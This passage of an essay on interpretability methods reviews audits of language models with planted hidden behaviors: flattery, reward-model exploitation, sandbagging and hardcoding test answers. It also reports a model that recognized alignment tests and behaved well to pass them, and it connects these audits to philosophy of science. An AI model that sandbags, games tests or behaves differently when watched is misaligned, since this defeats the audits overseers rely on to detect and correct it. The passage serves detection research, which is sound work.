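Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, later tried another tool on a replica of this model. They trained one small set of additional weights, the adapter, on many models with known planted behaviors so that each model would describe its own behavior. They then attached the adapter to the replica and asked it 100 general questions. The answers revealed 16 of the replica's 52 habits of exploiting reward models, compared with two without the adapter. The answers never mentioned the objective behind all 52 habits, which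 was to get high scores from reward models.

### Automated auditors

AuditBench replaces human teams with an AI agent so that researchers can repeat an audit many times. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviors in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattering users or favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They taught each behavior with either example conversations or invented documents describing it, and used one of two kinds of training to stop the model from confessing. They trained one model for each combination, 56 in all. The agent investigated each model and made ten guesses about its planted behavior, and an audit succeeded if any guess was right.

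| What the agent could use besides ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many varied conversations in which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many varied openings that the model's answer must follow | 51.6% |
| Answers after shifting activations toward "honesty" | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't look inside the model. Tools that look inside raised the agent's success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on average for models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. With the stronger training, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone.

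SAEs rarely helped the agent, but they did with one of the models that were skeptical of laws regulating AI. The agent found this skepticism in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with SAE features, which pointed it toward AI policy. With each of three other tools, it succeeded in 14 or 15 runs. Another model cheated on programming tasks by writing the expected test answers into its code. The SAE showed features for competitive programming problems, but the agent failed to guess the behavior. It had relevant evidence but lacked the right hypothesis, like someone who sees the chip's rhythms without knowing about registers.

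These success rates don't measure false alarms, because the agent still counts as successful if nine guesses are wrong and the tenth is right. Models pushed toward honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating these false leads. A guess scored as wrong may also be partly right, since the original Llama model could have quirks of its own.

With the introspection adapter, the agent succeeded in 59 percent of audits, about the same as with the best tool in the table. Shenoy and colleagues also measured false alarms for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. They used two sandbagging models that ten detection methods had failed to identify reliably in an earlier exercise. With the adapter, 33.0 percent of these models' responses reported some form of sandbagging, compared with 15.8 percent for models with other planted behaviors. At these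 rates, an auditor who takes one response from each of 100 models, ten of which sandbag, can expect about three correct alarms and 14 false ones. Comparing rates over many responses from each model would work better.

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly whether looking inside a model helps predict its decisions. Each of its 720 small models learned a hidden rule for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to buy a car, based on up to four of ten listed facts. Some models learned to explain their rule correctly, some to give no explanation, and some to describe a false rule based on different facts. An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one interpretability tool, and predicted the rest.

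When the models explained themselves correctly, asking them worked at least as well as any tool. When they didn't, gradient-based methods, which measure how sensitive the decision is to each fact, improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. SAEs, the logit lens and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues found that the outputs of these tools mostly reflected which facts appeared in the input and their values, and contained little information about which facts decided the answer. An agent reading these outputs could easily mistake a description of the input for the rule behind the decision.

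### Whether planted traits are realistic

The main objection to all these tests is that people put the answer into the system. A trait added by a short course of extra training may leave a clearer trace than one that develops gradually, so tools that find planted traits might miss natural ones. *Believe It or Not* (2025) provides good evidence for this worry. It found that asking a model about its "surprising beliefs" was an effective way to expose a planted falsehood, because the training documents had tended to present it as surprising.

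Szablewski and colleagues tried to make planting more realistic. They gave small language models harmless traits, such as a preference for Italian food, using seven training methods, and adjusted the training so that each trait appeared about equally often. One method worked the trait into data from the model's original training instead of adding it afterward. Models trained this way were often harder for the tools to read. Models trained on the outputs of another model that had the trait were also often harder to read, usually by a much larger margin. A tool's score on such a benchmark depends heavily on the method used to plant the trait, even when the behavior is the same. The researchers got so little from SAEs that they left them out of their main results.

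Planting can also make a trait harder to find, by damaging the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, retrained 80 of the Pando models because the originals had lost some of their ability to hold a conversation. Where retraining restored more general ability, the logit lens also tended to improve more at revealing the rule. Part of its failure in Pando may therefore come from the damage. To limit such damage, Wang and colleagues recommend mixing the weights of the original and trained models:

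new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × trained weights

With q = 1 the model keeps the full planted trait, and with q = 0 it is the original model. A value in between weakens the trait but keeps the model closer to the original.

A planted trait may also be weaker than its label suggests. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models before using them, and only seven passed. To pass, a model had to show its trait in more than half of its responses to suitable prompts, and clearly more often than a model without it. If an auditor finds nothing in a model that seldom shows its supposed trait, the tool may not be at fault.

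Zhong and colleagues argue that failure on planted traits is informative, because methods that struggle with simple rules are unlikely to cope with harder, natural ones. This is convincing when the model otherwise works normally and clearly follows the rule. Success is weaker evidence that a method will work on natural models, and more realistic training only partly solves this problem. People or language models wrote the programs behind InterpBench, and a short English sentence describes each AuditBench behavior. A tool that can find only concepts people already have could get a perfect score on both. Researchers could instead use networks that found their own solutions in ordinary training, such as the one that learned to do modular addition using Fourier transforms. But the correct account of how such a network works would have to come from the kind of analysis the test is supposed to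 check.

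## Theory-laden observation and realism about what is found

Natural scientists have no answer key, so they check one instrument against another and rely on theories to work out what each instrument measures. Philosophers have argued for over a century about how much of the result comes from nature and how much from the scientists' concepts. Interpretability researchers are in a similar position, but with one great advantage. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) points out that researchers can read every number in a network exactly, repeat any experiment perfectly and change whatever they like. However, they still lack an understanding of what the numbers mean.

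### Three claims about theory and observation

In 1906 the French physicist Pierre Duhem described a laboratory where a man watches a spot of light move along a scale. A mirror on a swinging iron bar reflects the light. The man tells a visitor that he is measuring the electrical resistance of a coil. He can't see the resistance, so he infers it from the light's movement using theories of electricity and magnetism. A visitor who rejected those theories would have no reason to accept the measurement.

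The American philosopher N. R. Hanson extended the point from instruments to eyesight in *Patterns of Discovery* (1958). He imagined the astronomers Tycho Brahe and Johannes Kepler watching the dawn. Tycho thinks the sun circles the earth, and Kepler thinks the earth circles the sun. Their eyes receive the same image, but Hanson argued that Tycho sees the sun rise while Kepler sees the earth turn toward it. Hanson called seeing "theory-laden". Lund writes in *Can Frames Solve the Problem of Theory-Laden Observation?* that the book had a decisive influence on Thomas Kuhn. Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) made the idea famous.

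*Disambiguating the Theory-Dependence of Observation thesis (TDOT)* (2011) criticizes both men for leaving the idea vague. The idea contains at least three claims, and each matches something interpretability researchers do.

One claim is that theory guides what people look for. Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes for latitude and longitude because they already had those concepts. This is true of nearly all research and fairly harmless, since choosing a question doesn't determine the answer, but it does mean that researchers can miss things they don't think to look for.

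Theory also shapes what people see. Hardly anyone looks at raw activations, so here the claim is mainly about instruments, as it was for Duhem. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the sparse autoencoder as their example. Its users assume that features are sparse and lie along directions. Those who choose the TopK design, which keeps only the most active units, also assume that a feature is seldom both faint and important. If a network used faint signals for something vital, the resulting list of features would omit them and give no sign of the gap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* makes the general point that models used to produce and interpret observations bring human concepts into the results.

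The last claim is that theory supplies the words used to report an observation. The physicist says "resistance", and the interpretability researcher says "coffee feature" or "rationalization". This kind of dependence is the easiest to undo, because anyone who doubts the word can use a plainer description, such as that a certain weighted sum is high on these texts and low on those. Avoiding the assumptions built into an autoencoder, by contrast, requires training a different one.

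### Theory-laden but not theory-determined

Kuhn's own evidence shows the limits of the thesis. In 1949 the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman showed people playing cards for a fraction of a second, including impossible ones such as a red six of spades. At first people confidently identified the impossible cards as ordinary ones. With longer exposures they began to hesitate, and most eventually saw what was wrong, so their expectations had influenced what they saw but did not determine it.

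The same thing happened with Othello, where linear probes for black and white were built on the researchers' concept and still scored badly. But as Duhem also noted, an experiment tests a group of hypotheses together, so a bad score shows only that at least one of them is wrong. Li and colleagues had assumed that the network encodes the colors of the discs and that it does so linearly. They gave up the assumption of linearity, and Nanda and colleagues later got much better results by giving up the assumption about color instead.

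Researchers can also measure the observer's contribution and subtract it. *Terminal obsession*, a defense of empiricism, argues that researchers can control and eliminate the influence of any particular theoretical term, and takes an example from astronomy. Astronomers once timed by eye when stars crossed a wire in the telescope, and some observers were consistently slower than others. In 1796 the head of the Greenwich observatory dismissed an assistant whose times were about 0.8 seconds later than his own. Later astronomers compared observers on the same stars and corrected for the difference, which they called the personal equation. A probe's score on a randomized network similarly measures what the method contributes by itself.

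It also matters little that an instrument relies on some theory, provided it isn't the theory under test. A mercury thermometer relies on mercury expanding steadily with heat, but this doesn't guarantee any particular melting point for lead. Similarly, a network could encode things along directions, as a linear probe requires, without encoding a game board. The test becomes circular when its assumptions guarantee the result, as they do when researchers allow any mapping at all between an algorithm and a network.

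James Bogen and James Woodward offered another reply in 1988 by separating data from phenomena. The melting of lead at about 327 degrees Celsius is a phenomenon, and no one reads it directly off a thermometer. Individual readings are data, and they scatter because of impurities, drafts and the habits of the person taking them. Scientists infer the melting point from many readings, and their theories explain the melting point rather than each reading.

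For a network, a probe's accuracy at one layer on one dataset is a piece of data, and so is an autoencoder's list of features. There is hardly any measurement error, so repeating the identical experiment teaches little. Results vary because of the researcher's choices, such as the dataset, the layer and the random starting values. Varying those choices and seeing which results persist is therefore the equivalent of taking many readings. By this standard, a feature that appears in only one of several autoencoders trained on the same activations is still just data. Llama-2's activations predict a place's location better than the spelling of its name does. This finding is a much better candidate for a phenomenon because it holds across models and regions, though it fails for New York.

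### Does manipulation show that something is real?

A finding can be stable and still describe nothing that the network uses. Philosophers who call themselves realists about science hold that its successful theories are roughly true and that the things they mention exist. Ian Hacking argued for the second claim in *Representing and Intervening* (1983). He described physicists who were looking for fractions of an electron's charge on a tiny ball of niobium. To adjust the ball's charge, they sprayed it with electrons or with positrons, the electron's positive counterpart. Theories of the electron may change, Hacking argued, but people who use electrons as a tool for investigating something else can't seriously doubt that electrons exist. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary philosophy of science* describes a wider shift toward seeing experiment as independent of fundamental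 theory.

Steering looks like a good parallel to the physicists' work, because researchers use a direction inside the model to investigate the model's behavior. Anthropic's usual alignment tests found no misaligned behavior in its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. As Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) recount in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the model had become better at recognizing tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this awareness, the rate of misaligned behavior rose to about 8 percent.

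But Hacking's argument was about existence, and the dispute here is about what a direction in activation space encodes and whether the network relies on it. The direction certainly exists, since any list of numbers of the right length defines one, and adding it to the activations will usually have some effect. Manipulating the direction doesn't by itself settle either question, as the patches that worked through dormant pathways showed. With Sonnet 4.5, subtracting a direction that made the model more cautious in general might also have increased misbehavior, so the rise to 8 percent doesn't by itself show that the direction encodes awareness of being tested.

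Joshi and colleagues conclude that successful steering identifies a way to change a network's behavior. To show that the network computes with the variable being steered, they would want the intervention to work on new kinds of input, affect only the concept in question and combine properly with the network's other computations. Hacking's case for electrons met a comparable standard, because physicists relied on several well-understood properties of electrons to build equipment that worked.

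### Agreement between methods

In 1913 the French physicist Jean Perrin argued for the existence of atoms by listing more than a dozen ways to calculate how many molecules there are in a standard quantity of gas. The methods used the jiggling of particles in water, the blue of the sky, radioactivity and other apparently unrelated things, and the answers all fell between about 6 and 7.5 × 10²³. This agreement would be an extraordinary coincidence if there were no molecules. In 1981 the philosopher William Wimsatt generalized the argument, claiming that what we can detect in several independent ways is probably not an artifact of any of them. He also warned that methods can look independent when they share a hidden assumption.

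Suppose three methods each wrongly report a feature in 20 percent of cases. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong together in 0.8 percent of cases (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If a shared assumption misleads all three in 15 percent of cases, they will be wrong together at least that often, and adding more methods that share the assumption won't lower that minimum.

Many interpretability methods share assumptions. Linear probes, sparse autoencoders and the J-lens all look for directions, and researchers often run them on similar text. The language models that label the features learned their vocabulary from people. If mood and topic are correlated in a collection of texts, a probe and an autoencoder may both detect the same mixture of the two.

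Some findings have more independent support. The behavior of some attention heads in the Othello network and the Sokoban network's use of extra computing time both fitted what the probes had found, and both could easily have turned out otherwise. Disagreement is also informative, as when forced detours exposed faults in the Manhattan network that a successful probe had missed. Two more kinds of probe would probably have missed them too.

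### Translating a network

Methods may also find the same direction without settling what it means. In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. Quine imagined a linguist among speakers of an unknown language. A rabbit runs past and someone says "gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", but the word might mean "undetached rabbit part", and pointing can't settle which, since the two are always present together. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but would first have to translate "the same", and a different translation of those words could make the answer fit "undetached rabbit part". Quine concluded that two translation manuals could fit everything the speakers would ever say and still conflict. On this view, there is no further fact for the linguist to find.

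Joshi and colleagues apply the point to networks, using the simpler example of the word "cold". A speaker who says it may be referring to the temperature, expressing discomfort or speaking metaphorically, and we can narrow the meaning only as far as our interactions with the speaker allow. Researchers can go further with a network than Quine's linguist could with a speaker, because they can inspect and change its internal states.

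How much this helps depends on whether the rival meanings ever apply to different cases. Some true sentences are not widely believed, so a better dataset could separate "true" from "widely believed". No choice of examples could separate "rabbit" from "undetached rabbit part", because the two apply in exactly the same situations, but this kind of disagreement makes no difference to predicting or controlling a network. The troubling cases are those that look like Quine's rabbit example only because nobody has yet built the right dataset.

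Donald Davidson replied in "Radical Interpretation" (1973) that interpreters have to assume that speakers are mostly right and mostly consistent. Without this principle of charity, we could make any sentence mean anything by attributing strange enough beliefs to the speaker. Davidson accepted that several translations might remain acceptable, but compared them to the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales, which record the same temperatures in different numbers.

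Charity is harder to apply to a language model because the model has learned from millions of writers who contradict one another, so it isn't obvious whom to interpret charitably. We will read a suitable direction as "true" if we assume that the model is mostly right about the world, but as "true according to this writer" if we assume only that it is mostly right about what a given writer would say next. The probe readings that reversed during the conversation about chakras fit the second assumption better.

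Charity also builds in a preference for human concepts. In 1974 Davidson argued that we could have no good reason to call something a language if we couldn't translate it into ours. Ayonrinde and Jaburi take seriously the possibility of alien concepts, which matter to a network's computation but which people cannot understand even with help. They think interpretability would face serious difficulty if there were many of these. They call the hope that there are few "explanatory optimism", but offer no argument that it is true. John Stuart Mill had a similar worry about rival hypotheses in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* quotes his suspicion that there were probably a thousand which "our minds are unfitted to conceive".

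The existing evidence concerns a milder possibility, that networks use concepts people happen not to have. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, reviews this evidence and concludes that networks probably learn both human and non-human concepts. What a network learns on one task often helps it with another, which suggests concepts of general use. But image changes that people barely notice can change a network's answer, and some image networks rely on textures that predict the right label and mean nothing to us. Freiesleben counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate about it, so a concept can become human over time, as "smartphone" did within the last century. By this standard, the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves may have made some of its concepts partly human, although it is unclear whether they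 can communicate about them.

### Do networks converge on the same representations?

If different networks, trained separately, arrived at the same representations, it would be harder to attribute the result to one analyst or one training run. Culcu (2025), in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, says we should expect such convergence if networks discover real patterns. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), by Minyoung Huh and colleagues, argues that networks are converging in this way, because models that can do more tasks have fewer workable representations to choose from and training favors the simpler ones. Huh and colleagues expect networks to end up with a shared statistical model of the world that produces the data.

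They tested this across vision and language. For about a thousand pictures with captions, they found each picture's ten nearest neighbors in a vision model's activations and each caption's ten nearest in a language model's. The score is the share of neighbors that the two lists have in common:

score = average of (number of shared neighbors / 10)

Huh and colleagues compared vision and language models by checking how many of an item's ten nearest neighbors were the same in both. The average overlap rose as the language models improved and reached about 0.16. Two lists of ten drawn at random from a thousand items would share about 1 percent, so chance does not explain the agreement. But more than eight neighbors in ten still differ, and the researchers left open whether the rest of the gap is noise or a deep difference.

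Later work supports part of the hypothesis. Rishi Jha and colleagues (2025) trained a system to translate between the embeddings of different text models, which are the lists of numbers the models use to summarize a text. They gave the system no examples of the same text embedded by both models, so it had to rely on similarities in how the two sets of embeddings were arranged. It still matched many of them correctly.

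Fabian Gröger and colleagues (2026) found that wider and deeper networks tend to get higher similarity scores even without any real correspondence, which can make models seem to converge as they grow. They corrected for this by shuffling which activations belonged to which input and comparing the real score with the shuffled ones. Most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. Vision and language models still matched on which inputs are neighbors, but not on how far apart they are.

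Even that agreement has several possible causes. The models learn from pictures and text that people made, and a caption writer has divided the scene into human concepts. Huh and colleagues themselves mention that researchers tend to build systems that resemble human thought. So networks could converge because they capture the world or how people describe it. Networks trained on data with little human selection, such as raw sensor readings, would be a better test.

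Convergence would also leave the choice of vocabulary largely open. Distances don't depend on the choice of axes, so even if two models represent exactly the same texts as similar, that is no reason to prefer one set of named directions over another.

### Explanations to extract, or constructions?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend a strongly realist view. They argue that a network that generalizes contains an explanation of its own behavior, in the form of computations over learned representations, and that the researcher's job is to extract it. In their view, an explanation must reproduce the network's outputs, and its intermediate steps must match the activations at each layer.

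Their main argument adapts Hilary Putnam's claim that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not roughly true. Networks make accurate predictions about new data, so it would likewise be a miracle if their representations corresponded to nothing in the world. This is plausible, but it may not settle much. The planetary network predicted orbits almost perfectly without having learned Newton's law, so its success required some regularity in the orbits, but not the one a physicist would name. The argument also relies on the network's success, so it does not support an analyst's account of the network, which needs successful predictions of its own.

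Ayonrinde and Jaburi are less absolute about what counts as the best explanation, and accept that it depends on the concepts people start with and on what they want to do. They quote the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob, who says that one can interpret a network only "at a given scale of precision", and add that someone must also choose how to measure precision. A complete list of the network's weights would match every activation but would not help anyone understand the network.

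To choose between explanations, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) propose a list of virtues in *Evaluating Explanations*. They start from an awkward case in which two teams studied the same network, trained on an algebraic task, and published explanations that both seemed valid but contradicted each other. One virtue is co-explanation, or how much an explanation E ties observations together:

co-explanation = log P(x₁, x₂, … | E) − [log P(x₁ | E) + log P(x₂ | E) + …]

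Suppose E implies that two tests will always give the same result, but not which result. Each outcome has a probability of ½ by itself, and the pair also has a probability of ½, compared with ¼ if the tests were unrelated. With logarithms to base 2, E earns one bit. Another virtue is being hard to vary, which means that no small change to E would raise the score

log P(observations | E) − complexity of E

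If a researcher adds "and also coffins" to rescue the label "coffee", the fit may improve by 3 bits while the label grows by 10 bits, so the score falls by 7.

Judged this way, current methods have clear weaknesses. Some active features in an autoencoder barely affect the network's output, so a researcher could change them without the explanation failing. Researchers usually study the circuits for each task separately and explain little about the parts that several tasks share. Ayonrinde and Jaburi are most hopeful about compact proofs, which use an explanation to prove a lower bound on the network's accuracy. A good explanation gives a high bound with a short proof, whereas checking every input gives the highest bound but requires the longest proof. Nobody yet knows how to produce useful proofs of this kind for large models.

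The virtues still leave the analyst with choices. Simplicity might mean few entities, a short description or a short program, and these criteria can rank explanations differently. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that an autoencoder trained for short descriptions instead of sparsity avoids some unwanted splitting of features. This is an improvement, but it also means the list of features depends on which kind of simplicity the researcher prefers.

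On the opposite view, representations are constructions. Culcu classified five influential papers and judged that three took this position and none was realist, but one person's judgment of five papers is not enough to show what the field thinks. The view is also ambiguous, because either the network or the analyst could do the constructing. Culcu describes representations as products of a network's design, data and training, which is compatible with realism about interpretability. A network might construct a category that corresponds to nothing in the world, such as a mixture of snow and wolves, and an analyst could still discover it there. The finding would be an artifact only if the analyst had constructed the category.

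### The pragmatic turn

Two of the largest interpretability teams have recently moved away from the goal of complete explanations. In December 2025 Google DeepMind's team announced that it had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and would focus on problems that matter for safety. It now measures progress with proxy tasks, which are tests chosen so that success would be real evidence of progress toward the larger goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* attributes the team's slow progress in 2024 partly to judging autoencoders by how well they rebuilt activations, because nobody knew what a given error implied. The team learned more from proxy tasks. For instance, it had predicted that classifiers built on a few autoencoder features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this mostly turned out to be false.

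Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic in December 2026. The team had aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into parts, but now favors work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, so reading what it does write may reveal less.

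One reader objected to DeepMind's plan, citing Newton and Darwin to argue that people who make the most important discoveries rarely know in advance what those discoveries will be good for. The team doesn't claim that more ambitious work is useless or should stop. A pragmatist can also set aside many philosophical questions, since a direction that reliably exposes bad behavior is useful whatever we call it.

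Joshi and colleagues think pragmatists can't easily avoid the question of structure. Success on a proxy task matters only if it carries over to the real goal, and it may not if several internal explanations would all produce success on the proxy. They point to edits of a model's knowledge that stop working when someone rephrases the question, and to probes that fail on new kinds of data. They accept practical success as good enough for exploration, but they want to identify and check the assumption a method's success depends on before anyone relies on the method for safety. A pragmatist could reply that varied tests would catch many of these failures without any theory, and that the assumptions may be just as hard to check in a large model.

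The two sides are closer than they sound, because Joshi and colleagues don't demand the same degree of uniqueness for every purpose.

| Purpose | What the evidence must pin down |
|---|---|
| Sorting inputs into two classes | Only the space as a whole; any reversible linear mixing of the coordinates is harmless |
| Steering a concept | The group of coordinates that carries the concept, which may be mixed among themselves |
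| Editing a piece of knowledge | Each coordinate separately, apart from order and scale |

An alarm that picks out suspicious transcripts for people to read only has to sort them, so it can work well even if nobody has labeled its coordinates correctly. Anthropic's investigations of its models' attacks require more than sorting. A report that a model "knew" its target was real is a claim about what the model represented, and the people who act on the report will take "knew" literally.
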